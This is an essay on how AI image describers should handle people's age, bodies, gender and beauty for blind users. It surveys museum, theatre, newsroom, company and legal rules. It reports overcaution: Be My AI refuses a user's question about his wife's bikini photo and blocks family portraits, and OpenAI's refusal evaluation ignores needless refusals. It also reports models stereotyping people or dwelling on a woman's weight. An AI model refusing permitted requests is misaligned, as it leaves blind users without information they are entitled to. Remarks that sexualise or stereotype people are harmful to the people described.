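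A blind user may be wrong to care so much about a partner's looks. In *Is It Bad to Prefer Attractive Partners?*, D'Alessandro (2022) points out that philosophers condemn lookism at work and in the courts but have rarely examined the almost universal preference for attractive partners. Even if that preference is wrong, it would be unfair to withhold from blind users details that sighted users are free to act on.

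If a man asks whether the woman in a photo is attractive, a yes or no probably won't tell him what he wants to know. Widdows distinguishes conforming to the beauty ideal from being desirable to a particular person, and either can occur without the other. The model could ask what he likes, then describe her broad shoulders or crooked smile. This is more useful to him and avoids making a general judgment of her attractiveness.

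She could still object to a sexualised description, or to a guess about her figure if she has posted only her face. Her choice of photograph limits what other users can see, and a guess would override that choice. A friend standing next to her has not joined the app, so the model has little reason to describe the friend's body.

A caption that the app attaches to her profile for every screen reader user calls for more caution than a private answer. She should be able to read and correct it. Facebook hesitated to ask uploaders to check its descriptions, partly because checking takes work and partly because blind users might feel indebted to the uploaders. Those worries seem weaker on dating apps, where people already put effort into how they present themselves.

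### A family photo of someone who has died

Suppose a blind woman asks about a photograph of her father, taken a few months before he died. He can't consent or correct a mistake. Whether or not the dead can be wronged, it still makes sense to apply Nussbaum's standard for the sleeping lover and ask whether her father would have minded. She can judge that much better than the company that built the model.

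Her relationship with him also justifies more detail than a stranger would need. Facebook found that screen reader users wanted more information about pictures from friends and family. She might want to know how he was standing, whether he was wearing his usual hat, and what his expression was while her brother talked.

The photograph may also show that the father had become very thin. If his blind daughter asks how he looked, the model can fairly answer, "His cheeks are hollow and his shirt hangs loosely," because a sighted daughter would see this immediately. "He looks close to death" would be an inference. If she asks only which beach it was, the model should not bring up his weight.

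When a woman asks about a photo of a man who has died, the greater danger may be that the model tries to be kind. If it adds "a twinkle in his eye" to please her, it invents a detail she can no longer check with him, and she may come to remember him that way. If her living brother is also in the photo, he can object to how he is described on the same grounds as anyone else.

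## What do guidelines for human describers say?

Museums, theatres and film companies mostly advise their describers to mention how people look, because they want blind audiences to know roughly what sighted audiences know. Newsrooms mostly tell reporters to leave looks out, because they worry more about treating the people in their stories fairly.

W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main technical standard for websites, contain no rules about age, bodies or beauty. They require an image that carries information to have a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose". A web developer could meet that requirement with "a woman on a beach" or with a paragraph about her, depending on what the picture is for.

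### Age, body, gender, skin tone and beauty

Museums have some of the most detailed rules for describing pictures. Cooper Hewitt's *On Striving for Digital Inclusion* covers both alt text of about fifteen words and long descriptions, which can be several paragraphs. Hanley and colleagues quote similar guidelines from the Museum of Contemporary Art Chicago (MCA).

Audio description is a spoken commentary that describers fit into the gaps in the dialogue of films and plays. Netflix's *Audio Description Style Guide v2.5* (2023) sets out the company's requirements for its films and series. For the theatre, *Describing Diversity* (Hutchinson, Thompson and Cock, 2020) sets out twelve principles for VocalEyes, a British organisation that supplies audio description. The three researchers drew them up after surveying 219 describers, theatre professionals and blind or visually impaired people, and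 interviewing 22. Before the show, VocalEyes also sends listeners a recorded introduction, 10 to 15 minutes long, which contains most of the description of characters' looks.

Both museums let describers judge age by eye, using a short list of words that runs from "baby" and "toddler" to "adult" and "older person". These words are broad enough that describers don't have to decide whether the woman on the beach is 55 or 65. Netflix asks for more precision, such as "late thirties" or "fifties", and theatre describers also tend to name a decade. Unlike a model describing a holiday snapshot, though, a theatre describer may know the answer, because a play has a script and VocalEyes asks actors roughly how old their characters are.

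Cooper Hewitt tells describers to mention "immediately noticeable" features, including stature and physical disabilities. Netflix lists build, height, hair texture, and skin and eye colour. Such details help listeners tell characters apart, but Fryer (2023) points out in *Erasure or over-exposure?* that the most useful distinctions tend to be socially sensitive ones, like age and body shape. Hutchinson and colleagues decided against a list of approved words for such traits because acceptable wording changes over time and depends on the play.

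Both museums default to "person". The MCA allows gendered words when gender is "clearly evident and verifiable", and Cooper Hewitt allows them when it is "clearly performed and/or verifiable". Hanley and colleagues point out that the "or" lets a describer go by appearance alone, and Cooper Hewitt's own examples freely use gendered words on that basis ("A man plays a tenor saxophone"). Netflix forbids guessing gender if the plot doesn't establish it.

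For skin, the museums recommend terms like "light-skinned" and "dark-skinned", and Cooper Hewitt suggests borrowing the names of the five emoji skin tones. Describers may name an ethnicity only if they know it. Describing skin tone can still involve some guesswork. Another MCA text, by Majumdar in *Reading Images*, describes a father on Lesbos as having "tan skin" but also mentions that the photograph is black and white, which means it shows how light or dark his skin is but not that it is tan.

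None of these guidelines tells describers to say whether someone is beautiful. Cooper Hewitt wants people described "without implications of judgement", Netflix says descriptions should not be opinionated, and Majumdar asks describers to set opinion aside. But one of Cooper Hewitt's example descriptions, of a 1967 drawing of a car, mentions a woman with a "flirtatious smile" wearing "nothing but a skimpy red bikini" and sunglasses. The short version mentions only a "blonde woman in a red bikini". The longer version is arguably truer to the drawing, because the artist presumably meant her to look flirtatious.

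Hutchinson and colleagues reviewed 26 of VocalEyes' theatre introductions and found that describers wrote about women's bodies more richly and at greater length than men's. One said of a character that "despite her burgeoning beauty, she has a brusque tomboy-ish quality". Under the twelve principles, describers should now avoid judgements, but they may deliberately adopt a production's attitude to women if they tell listeners so at the start. Netflix similarly allows opinions when the "content demands it". Both exceptions assume a play or film with a point of view to convey. A holiday snapshot rarely has one, so neither exception gives a model much reason to call a woman in it beautiful.

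### News reporting

Journalists start from the opposite default. *Proper Word Choice*, a chapter of a University of Arkansas journalism textbook, says reporters should mention someone's age, race, sex or physical appearance only when it is relevant to the story, such as a report on a missing person. *AP Style Women*, Writing Explained's secondhand summary of the Associated Press's rules, says stories should not physically describe women or express surprise that an attractive woman is good at her job. The wording is probably old, because one of the examples concerns Golda Meir, who left office as Israel's prime minister in 1974.

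Reporters are also supposed to ask the people they describe. RTDNA's *Guidelines for Racial Identification*, for broadcast journalists, calls the individual the most reliable source on their own race, followed by their family. If neither can confirm it, RTDNA suggests that reporters consider leaving race out unless they can verify it another way. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Inclusive Language Resources*, which refers readers to the AP stylebook, recommends asking disabled people how they want to be described.

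These rules were written for articles and don't fully suit alt text. If an article about a senator doesn't mention her grey hair, sighted readers can still see it in the photograph, but blind readers won't know about it unless the alt text mentions it. The Open Notebook's *Guide to Using Alt-text to Make Images More Accessible* says whether to include age, weight or hair is "not fully settled" and mainly advises newsrooms to be consistent.

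| Guidelines | Mention traits by default? | May the describer infer them? | Prefer the subject's own wording? | Allow appraisals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper Hewitt | Yes | Age, yes; gender, if "clearly performed"; ethnicity, no | No rule | No |
| MCA Chicago | Age, yes; race and gender, when needed to understand the image | Age, yes; gender, only if verifiable | Hanley and colleagues quote no rule | No |
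| Hutchinson and colleagues | When relevant, in a broad sense | Better to ask the actor | Yes, though the describer chooses the final words | Only as a declared strategy |
| Netflix | Yes, for main and relevant supporting characters | Age, yes; race and gender, no | No rule | Only if the content demands it |
| News reporting | No, only when relevant | Race, no | Yes | No |
| Web Content Accessibility Guidelines | Depends on the image's purpose | No rule | No rule | No rule |

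Cooper Hewitt usually gives less detail than the table implies. The museum's rule is to share whatever the describer can see, but most of its short alt texts leave out skin tone and many leave out age. Only the long description of the saxophonist mentions "medium-dark skinned". Blind visitors get the gist first and can choose to hear more.

### Rules that recur, and how they conflict

The most common rule is to describe what is visible. Sina Bahram, who helped write Cooper Hewitt's guidelines, describes skin colour but not ethnicity because "one can be seen, and the other one is inferred". The American Anthropological Association's *Guidelines to Create Image Descriptions* illustrates the difference with a portrait of Nell. Because Nell has supplied the details, the caption can read "a white woman with short black hair". A describer who didn't know how Nell identifies would write "light-skinned"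 instead.

Another rule is to mention a trait for everyone or for no one. Netflix tells describers not to single out a character because of a specific trait. Hutchinson and colleagues' review found that describers almost always mentioned that a character was Black but often didn't mention that one was white. Listeners who know this habit will assume a character is white when the describer doesn't mention race. University of Colorado Boulder's *Identity and Inclusion in Alt Text* includes a question from accessibility specialist Léonie Watson about what readers picture when someone is described only as "a person".

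A theatre audience doesn't have time to hear everyone described fully. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest stating a default once for each production, such as "an all-White cast", rather than repeating it for each character. If the cast is mixed, the description should cover everyone, including the majority.

The third rule is relevance, which is harder to apply because people disagree about what is relevant. VocalEyes' describers proposed that a detail is relevant if "an outcome would be different" without it. One theatre professional replied, in effect, that this left open who decides. In the survey, theatre professionals were less likely than describers or blind people to think that casting choices made a trait relevant. One of the twelve principles is that, if in doubt, "something will almost always be relevant to someone in the audience", which almost removes relevance as a filter. Dicapta's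 *Embracing Diversity in Audio Description* (2024) also favours including race and ethnicity, partly for representation.

At the other extreme, Sam Fox School's *Writing Alternative Text and Image Descriptions* says that alt text for a staff portrait should just be "Headshot of X". That is sensible if visitors only want to know whose page they are on, but a blind student can go through the whole staff directory without learning what anyone in it looks like.

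An example shows how relevance can conflict with treating everyone alike. Suppose a university reports that a chemist has become the oldest person to win a certain prize, and the photograph shows her in a laboratory with two colleagues. The caption could be:

- "A white-haired woman in a lab coat shows a flask to two colleagues."
- "A white-haired woman shows a flask to a man with a brown beard and a woman with a black ponytail."
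- "Three people in lab coats look at a flask."

The first caption follows the relevance guideline, since the story is about her age, but she is the only person whose looks it mentions. The second treats all three people alike, but it mentions a beard and a ponytail that have nothing to do with the prize. At twenty words, it is also over Cooper Hewitt's limit. The third also treats them alike, but a listener couldn't tell that the picture shows an older woman at work.

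A reasonable compromise in this case is "A white-haired woman in a lab coat shows a flask to two younger colleagues." The describer mentions age because it is relevant to the story, and then does so for everyone in the picture. This won't always work. If the story were about the contents of the flask, the describer would leave out her white hair as irrelevant, though a blind reader might still want to know about it. The describer also has to know what the story is before starting.

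### Why there is no easy way round the problem

Hanley and colleagues compared the two museums with Facebook's automatic alt text, using each organisation's public statements. The museums describe age freely and sometimes describe gender. Facebook blocked gender words and "young" but kept "baby" and "child", presumably because people rarely disagree about who is a baby.

Scale explains part of the difference. The MCA's collection had about 2,500 pieces, so its staff could look into each one, which Facebook couldn't do for every upload. But Hanley and colleagues don't think the differences are simply between people and software. People also put others into categories those others wouldn't choose for themselves, and software can report how confident it is. Facebook tested showing its confidence for each tag, but users found this "cumbersome and hard to interpret", so it began every description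 with "Image may contain".

The paper's most useful idea is that a describer can be unsure for several reasons. The software may have misread the picture. The category may be vague, or may not be something a picture can show, as with gender. Or the description may be correct and clear but out of place. Facebook required up to 98 percent confidence for its most sensitive tags, which only helps prevent misreadings. A model could predict with 98 percent confidence that viewers would call the woman on the beach "older", and there might still be no reason to mention it.

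Hanley and colleagues then consider two ways to avoid these judgements. One is to describe only visible features and let the listener draw conclusions, as the museums mostly recommend and as nearly all of Bennett's participants preferred. Hanley and colleagues see the appeal but find three problems with it:

- Someone still has to choose the features. Sighted people judge gender or age from many subtle cues, some of which they couldn't name, while a description passes on a few obvious ones.
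- When there are only a few details, each one counts for too much. A listener who hears "person" and "red nail polish" may well conclude that the person is a woman. "Long hair" may suggest one thing alone and another next to "guitar".
- What seems plainly visible depends on which differences a society cares about. Where everyone had similar skin, people might have no words for skin tone.

The same problems arise with age. "Grey hair" describes a feature, but a listener told only that a woman has grey hair may imagine a 70-year-old when her face looks 45.

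The other strategy is to use face recognition to name people instead of describing them. A blind user already knows a good deal about a friend who is named, but would learn almost nothing from a stranger's name, and wouldn't learn from a friend's name that the friend's hair had changed. The people in the photographs might also have to accept face recognition to avoid a bad description when they wanted neither, and blind users could feel that they had forced this choice on their friends. Cooper Hewitt tells describers to give a recognisable person's physical attributes as well as their name.

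Of the two, describing visible features seems much easier to defend. Hanley and colleagues were writing about a system that produced a fixed list of tags. Users can now ask follow-up questions, which partly makes up for a poor first selection of details. But people listening to a caption on a public post still get only what it mentions.

### What a model can follow from the picture alone

A model can follow several of these rules using only the image. It can describe hair, clothes and mobility aids, write "person" when gender is unclear, leave out opinions about beauty, and give the people in one photograph similar amounts of detail. It can also use the museums' broad age words, although it will sometimes put people in the wrong age group.

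To judge which details are relevant, a model needs information about why someone is looking at the picture. The photograph of the chemist doesn't show that she won a prize, but the article would include this, and the user's question might too. A model may also need more than one image to treat people consistently. If it captions a theatre company's portraits one at a time, it can't detect that it has mentioned skin tone only for the Black actors.

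Surrounding text does not reliably show how people want to be described. VocalEyes learned this partly when a blind theatregoer who had heard the recorded introduction met one of the actors before a show and said something like, "Ah, so you are the curvy one." The actor wasn't offended, but the theatre asked VocalEyes to prevent a repeat. For a while VocalEyes asked listeners not to use the descriptions when they met the cast, but it became uncomfortable about putting that burden on them. It now recommends a questionnaire that asks actors about their character's build, hair and skin, and how they themselves would like to be identified.

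Asking performers to describe themselves also has drawbacks. One performer said the exercise made them and a colleague of colour "out ourselves" in front of people who didn't have to. A describer complained that an actor had "defined himself, rather than described himself", which did little to help listeners picture him.

The researchers also filled in the questionnaire, and Louise Fryer, a describer and friend of theirs, turned their answers into short portraits. She describes one researcher as "not as thin as she'd like to be". That is fine from a friend working from the researcher's own answers, but it would be an insult and an ungrounded inference from a model that had only seen her photograph.

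Like models, human describers often have to work without the subject's help. On large productions they may have little contact with the cast, and a museum can't question the sitter in an old portrait. But human describers can sometimes ask the subject, while a model captioning a stranger's photograph usually can't. The person who uploads the picture could sometimes help. For example, a photo app could invite a user to add a line about her aunt before it captions a beach snapshot of her, though the user may not know whether her aunt would mind being called "older".

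## How have AI companies and the law drawn the line?

A company that captions hundreds of millions of photographs can't question everyone in them, so it needs rules that software can apply to strangers. Companies have tried deleting words from a system's vocabulary, switching off functions, hiding faces from the model and training the model to refuse. Each method has left blind users without some information that sighted people can see.

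### Shorter vocabularies

Facebook's first automatic alt text used a fixed list of tags, so the company could settle many questions about describing people by editing the list. Its researchers started with 200 candidate concepts and kept 97. They dropped "young", for example, because its meaning depends on context (a 35-year-old is young for a judge but old for a gymnast).

Deleting a tag is easy to enforce because the software can't attach a tag it doesn't have. But the deletion applies to every photograph, including those where nobody would dispute the tag.

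Facebook required a confidence of about 80 percent for most of the tags that survived, and up to 98 percent for the sensitive ones. Suppose it attached one sensitive tag to 1 percent of the 350 million images uploaded each day, which is 3.5 million tags. If the scores are reliable, a 98 percent threshold allows at most 70,000 wrong tags a day, while an 80 percent threshold allows up to 700,000. The higher threshold also leaves out more correct tags. A sensitive tag that scores 97 percent is very probably right, but the listener never hears it and can't tell whether the thing is missing from the picture or the software was slightly unsure.

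Neither technique works well on a vision-language model, which has no list of tags to edit. If a developer blocked the word "young", the model could still write "youthful", "girlish" or "in her twenties".

Google also changed its vocabulary. In February 2020 it told developers that its Cloud Vision service, which labels images for other companies' software, would replace "man" and "woman" with "person". Its reason was that appearance doesn't reveal gender. The change spares people like the non-binary participants in Bennett's study from being mislabeled as men or women. But a blind user whose app relied on the service would hear "person" for both the bride and the groom in a wedding photo.

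In June 2022, Microsoft began withdrawing functions of its Face service that other companies' software used to estimate a person's age, gender and emotional state from a photograph, and to report their smile, hair, facial hair and makeup. It closed them to new customers immediately and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. Microsoft said the functions raised questions about privacy and could expose people to stereotyping and discrimination.

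Microsoft made an exception for accessibility and named Seeing AI as an app that would keep the functions. It apparently thought that an age estimate could be worth giving to a blind person even if it was not worth selling to a shop or an employer. Accuracy can't have been the reason, since Seeing AI gave inconsistent ages and genders for one of Bennett's participants. A side effect of the exception was that another company making an app for blind people could no longer use the age estimates that Microsoft used in its own.

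### The months when Be My AI lost its faces

Be My Eyes began as a service that connects blind people to sighted volunteers. In March 2023 it started testing Be My AI, which used GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people took part in the pilot, which ran until early August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on the model. By September the test group had grown to 16,000 people, who together requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

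Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand, was one of the early testers. He came across a social media picture whose accompanying text described a "woman with blond hair looking happy". The model told him that she was wearing a dark blue shirt and taking a selfie in a full-length mirror, and he could then ask what shoes she had on. After a few months, the app stopped describing faces and told him it had obscured them for privacy reasons, Deccan Herald reported in 2023. Mosen was disappointed and thought he should have the same information as a sighted person.

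Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the newspaper that the model could recognise some people, mainly public figures. OpenAI also worried that the model would make inappropriate remarks about faces, such as judging someone's gender or emotional state. Blurring deals with both worries, because the model can't recognise or comment on a face it never receives, but it is very crude. It would have removed the expression of the woman on the beach and the lines around her eyes, which are some of the best evidence of her age. It would also have left her figure and swimsuit in full view, so it would have done little to prevent a sexualised description.

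Be My AI could also refuse to describe a body. A user called Michael reported one refusal in a comment on 7 September under *Introducing Be My Eyes' Virtual Volunteer* (2023), a podcast page on AppleVis, a website for blind users of Apple products. He wrote that he had asked for a closer description of a photo of his wife in a bikini, and the app replied that it was a respectful AI and wanted to protect the privacy of the person in the photo. His wife, who was listening, laughed and asked why she would be posing in a bikini on a beach if she had wanted privacy.

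This account is one man's recollection and doesn't include the photo or the exact question. It is still useful because the refusal protected someone who was in the room and didn't want protection. The model couldn't have determined that from the picture, since a photo of a stranger in a bikini would look much the same. Michael could have told it, but if the app accepted every such claim, users could easily get around the restriction by lying.

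The next day, another user on the same page found that the app was describing faces again, which it did for three days. On 11 September, Michael tried a portrait of his nephew holding a dog. The app had previously described it "beautifully", including the boy's smile, but this time he got a notice that the image "was blocked because it may contain sensitive content". He got the same notice for a birthday card from his grandmother.

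Users argued about how much to complain. Several wanted a switch that would let adults turn off the content filter. One told the others to be grateful for a free app or build their own, and another feared that a single news story about a child using the app to look at a brother's magazine could make everyone lose the technology. One user, Panais, thought the content mattered less than who decides to allow or block it. Sighted adults choose for themselves what to look at, and Panais wanted blind adults to have the same choice.

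Redmond, writing for the charity Vision Ireland, described arguments in Facebook groups "at boiling point". Be My Eyes responded on 18 September with *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). The statement called the lack of facial description "frustrating and disappointing" and blamed OpenAI's privacy precautions and a patchwork of laws. It said users were asking for basic descriptions rather than identification. Without such descriptions, blind people found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos.

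The company warned that it might not be able to fully restore the feature soon. According to Redmond, it updated its privacy policy the next morning, and Be My AI was describing faces again shortly afterwards. When he asked the chief executive what had happened, he learned only that the feature was currently working.

OpenAI set out its position a week later, in the system card. Testers had repeatedly asked about the visible characteristics of people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. OpenAI accepted that a sighted person gets this information by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror, so it would let Be My Eyes describe "features of faces and people" without naming the people. It also hoped to find a way to let blind users identify people one day.

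This was a sensible place to draw the line, but it didn't prevent the model from making judgments about people's appearance. Redmond reports that the app called someone's hair messy, and once gave him a person's name unprompted. As a joke, he asked whether the young man in a photo was "a fine specimen of a man". The app replied that he appeared "well-presented" and had "a pleasant demeanor".

Redmond compares the dispute to a taxi ride with a guide dog. Society decided long ago that a blind passenger's right to bring the dog outweighs the driver's objection to an animal in the car. He thinks society hasn't decided whether blind people's right to accurate descriptions should similarly outweigh the objections of people who don't want AI to analyse their faces. One difference is that the driver can see the dog, whereas someone in a photograph usually never learns that a model has described them.

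### Refusing to guess

When deciding which questions about people GPT-4V should answer, OpenAI was particularly concerned about ungrounded inferences, such as answers to "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?" about a person in a photo. Outside testers had found that early versions produced stereotypes when asked to choose between options and explain the choice. They had also found that the model dwelt on a woman's body weight in response to one open-ended request for advice.

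At launch, OpenAI's model was supposed to refuse to identify people, make ungrounded inferences about them, or state sensitive traits such as age and race. The refusal on age is the hardest to explain, because a face does show evidence of someone's age. OpenAI based it on potential harm rather than poor accuracy. It had tested the model on public collections of face photographs, asking it to pick the right gender, race or age from five options, and found that it did about equally well on all of them. The company reasoned that even equally accurate guesses could do unequal harm, depending on where people used them. For example, an age estimate could help a blind woman picture her new neighbour, but it could also help an employer reject older applicants.

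To train the refusals, OpenAI collected prompts from its testers, had people review them, and paired each with the desired reply. For a photo of a person and the question "What is this person's personality type?", the reply was "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." In the company's own evaluation after training, the model refused 100 percent of requests for ungrounded inferences.

That figure covers only requests that the model ought to refuse, so a model that refused every question about every person would also have scored 100 percent. The evaluation didn't measure how often GPT-4V turned down reasonable questions, such as whether a man in a photo has a beard. OpenAI also scored the style of the refusals, counting only short ones as correct, and the share of correct ones rose from 7.5 percent to 50 percent. Short refusals avoid lecturing users, but a blind user who hears only "I can't help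 with that" won't learn that asking about grey hair might work where asking about age did not.

OpenAI described its approach as "conservative" and hoped the model might later answer questions about people in low-risk contexts. It left open whether models should infer gender, race or emotion at all, and whether visually impaired people should get special consideration. Microsoft had given them that consideration through its exception for Seeing AI, and OpenAI had partly done so through its permission for Be My Eyes. An exception for a particular app is practical because the company doesn't have to check who is blind, but it doesn't help blind people who ask ChatGPT directly, as some of Sharma's participants did.

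By the following year, OpenAI had a less blunt rule, though it applied to voices. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) distinguishes between traits a recording could never reveal, such as a speaker's intelligence or attractiveness, and traits it plausibly could, such as an accent. The model should refuse to guess the speaker's intelligence. If a user asks about the accent, it should give a hedged answer like "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent."

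The evaluation was also better because it counted unnecessary refusals as mistakes. The share of correct responses rose from 60 percent in an early version to 84 percent in the released one.

Applied to photographs, the same rule would allow "From the photo, she looks about 60" but still forbid guessing her politics. OpenAI did not extend the rule to images in the card. For images, it reported only that it had updated its safeguards and had found no new risks beyond those in its earlier cards. The rule would also give no clear answer about attractiveness, which is easy to class as ungrounded when the model has only heard a voice. A photograph shows the face but leaves open whose taste the model should apply.

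### The rules now in force

OpenAI has one document for how its models should behave, the Model Spec, and another for what people may do with them. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI did this because models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address.

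Several of the core values in OpenAI's Model Spec bear on a request to describe someone. Faithfulness to intent counts against mentioning a stranger's figure when the user hasn't asked about it. Honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, which favours "she looks about 60" over "she is 60". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms. The people affected presumably include the person in the photograph, even though she takes no part in the conversation.

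The values are much less helpful when they conflict, as they do when a blind man asks whether a stranger is pretty. Answering would respect his agency by giving him information he can use as he likes, but it would mean judging the stranger, which is at odds with caring for her. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about the document in general in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He thinks many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

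OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style, which leaves more to the model's judgment and to the people giving it instructions. It is therefore important whose instructions take priority. The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), puts the company's own fixed rules first, followed by its adjustable rules, the developer's instructions and then the user's. Guidelines come last, and a model may set them aside if the context suggests it should. Mowshowitz found this ordering fundamentally unchanged in the new version.

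A museum that builds a guide on an OpenAI model can tell it to say "older person" and never give an age in years. A shop can tell it to describe the build of everyone modelling its clothes. Users can ask for more, but only within what the museum or shop allows. By default, the model should not treat words inside a picture as instructions, so printing "call her gorgeous" across a photo should not change the description.

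Mowshowitz also noticed that the new Spec puts more stress on not exposing private personal information in its explanation of what the fixed rules are for. Guessing that a woman is pregnant or ill might expose such information, but describing her hair or clothes rarely would, because the user already has the picture.

The models may not always follow these rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the new version, points out that OpenAI admits its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

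The rules for users changed a few weeks later. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, have no clause specifically about describing adults' looks. They do forbid harassment, so using ChatGPT to write cruel captions for a colleague's holiday photos would break them. They also forbid "evaluation or classification of individuals" based on personal traits or biometric data, including "inferring sensitive attributes".

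OpenAI seems to have written that last clause with systems for sorting and ranking people in mind. The clause gives social scoring and profiling as examples, and its wording is close to the European Union's ban on social scoring. Neighbouring clauses, on reading emotions at work and predicting crime from personal traits, also resemble EU prohibitions. Read literally, though, the clause could cover a blind woman who asks how old her new neighbour looks, which was probably not intended. A cautious developer might conclude from it that an app shouldn't estimate age at all, and a sentence on accessibility would prevent that.

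The policies are more specific about children, and prohibit "shaming or otherwise stigmatizing the body type or appearance of minors". The clause is in a list about teenagers' use of OpenAI's products, but its wording protects minors in general, so it should also apply when an adult uploads a school photograph. It would allow "a boy with a round face and a red jumper" but not "a chubby boy who should skip dessert". OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists clearer protections for children and teenagers among its reasons. The policies also ban sexualising anyone under 18. For adults they ban "non-consensual intimate content", but it is unclear whether that covers a leering caption for an ordinary beach photo.

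A bigger gap is that usage policies are rules for users. If a photographer asks for plain alt text and the model adds that the swimsuit is unflattering, the photographer has done nothing wrong. Only the Model Spec, or the training behind it, can prevent that remark.

Other companies' public rules draw a similar line. In 2024, Anthropic published instructions for its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model to behave as if it were completely face blind. Claude could describe a person as someone who didn't recognise them would, so the rule stopped it from naming people but not from describing them. Google's and xAI's policies cover what users do. Google's list of prohibited uses for generative AI, as revised in December 2024, forbids harassment and pornographic content, and xAI's policy of January 2025 forbids depicting real people in a pornographic manner. Meta's internal standards for chatbots, leaked in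 2025, were more detailed about what a bot may tell someone about their looks.

### Biometric law

Illinois and Europe were cited in 2023 as places where analysing faces could get a company into legal trouble. Their laws mostly cover recognising or categorising people, and an ordinary caption describing someone's age or build is a borderline case.

The EU's AI Act regulates biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to categories based on biometric data such as facial images. Its preamble lists age, sex, hair colour, eye colour and tattoos among the possible categories. On a broad reading, a model that looks at a face and writes "about 60" is categorising someone biometrically. But the definition covers systems whose purpose is to categorise people, so a narrower reading would exclude a model that describes holiday snapshots. The narrower reading seems more natural for a general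 image-description model, but it would not help a company that sold the same model as an age-sorting tool.

Even on the broad reading, the Act does not ban the caption. Its ban, which has applied since 2 February 2025, covers systems that use biometric data to infer someone's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include age or build, so a model that said whether a man looks gay would come much closer to breaking the law than one that said whether he looks old.

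The Act also imposes heavier duties, such as risk management and human oversight, on systems that categorise people by sensitive or protected characteristics. Its preamble links these characteristics to the special categories in EU data protection law, which include race and health but not age or build. The duties therefore probably don't cover a caption that says "about 60" or "heavyset", although "she looks anorexic" would be a claim about health. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

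A lighter duty under the EU AI Act might apply. From August 2026, deployers of a biometric categorisation system must inform the people exposed to it. Someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer, so a blind man who asks about a family photo would not have to notify the relatives in it. A platform that sorted every uploaded face by age might have to notify many people.

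Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get a person's written consent before it collects a biometric identifier, such as a fingerprint or a scan of face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 or more if it doesn't. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over a feature that suggested names for faces in photos. If describing a face required such a scan, an app like Be My AI could hardly operate in Illinois, because it couldn't get written consent from strangers in the background of a photo.

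The law's definition of a biometric identifier excludes photographs, demographic data and physical descriptions such as height, weight and hair colour, so the caption "a heavyset man of about 60 with grey hair" falls outside it. Calling him handsome wouldn't make the caption an identifier either. It is still an open question whether the law covers the processing that produces the caption. A vision encoder turns the image patches that show a face into vectors, and a plaintiff could argue that this amounts to scanning the face's geometry.

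In 2024, a federal appeals court rejected a related claim against Meta because the numerical face signatures in that case could not identify anyone. The same reasoning should help a company whose model only describes people. It would help less if the model, like GPT-4V, could recognise some people but had been trained to refuse to identify them.

On a help page from about 2023, Be My Eyes explained that it had withheld facial descriptions from users in Illinois to protect the service for everyone else. It believed the descriptions were legal there, since Be My AI does not identify faces, but decided not to take the risk. A blind person in Chicago couldn't get a description of a relative's face that the app would have provided in Indiana.

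## Why do models remark on women's looks and sexualise them?

Models remark on women's looks largely because of their training data. People who post pictures of women online often write about the women's looks, and a model trained on their captions learns to do the same. The rules that companies write for their models mostly hold back remarks that the models would otherwise make.

### The words that come with the pictures

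Training a vision-language model takes a huge number of pictures with matching text, and the web is the cheapest source. LAION-400M, a public collection, pairs 400 million pictures with the alt text from their web pages. Some alt text just describes the picture, but a shop may use it to sell a dress, and a pornographic site to attract visitors. *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022) cites an audit that found pornographic pictures and misogynistic text in LAION-400M. It also cites an analysis that found that language on the internet associates women with appearance, sex and the kitchen, and men with engineering, sport and power.

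If most captions of actresses describe their dresses and most captions of government ministers mention their speeches, a model trained on them will tend to mention clothes for women and work for men, even if every caption is true.

Some smaller datasets record opinions about people's looks as if they were facts. CelebA has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces with 40 labels, according to *How LLMs See People* (Roxo, Marcos and Gonçalves, 2026). Each label is a yes or a no, and the list includes "Attractive" and "Chubby" as well as "Eyeglasses". Software trained on these labels learns to predict the annotators' taste the same way it learns to detect glasses. It is unclear how much CelebA affects current models, which use far more data.

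ImageNet, another widely used collection, took its categories from WordNet, a catalogue of English words from the 1980s. *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues, 2020) points out that WordNet contained many misogynistic terms, which ImageNet's workers then attached to pictures of real people. ImageNet's maintainers later removed 1,593 of the 2,832 categories for people.

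Annotators also add details that the picture doesn't show, like the crowd-workers who decided that a woman in a photograph was a grandmother. Models then learn to predict these guesses. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which models trained on COCO's captions described women as wearing pink dresses when they weren't.

### How training ties those words to faces

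CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match pictures with text. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and each produces a vector. Training takes a batch of pictures with their captions and adjusts both encoders so that each picture's vector points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's vector, and away from the vectors of the other captions. This is contrastive training. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how well their directions agree. For picture i and caption j in a batch of N pairs:

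P(caption j | picture i) = exp(cos(i, j) / T) ÷ [exp(cos(i, 1) / T) + … + exp(cos(i, N) / T)]

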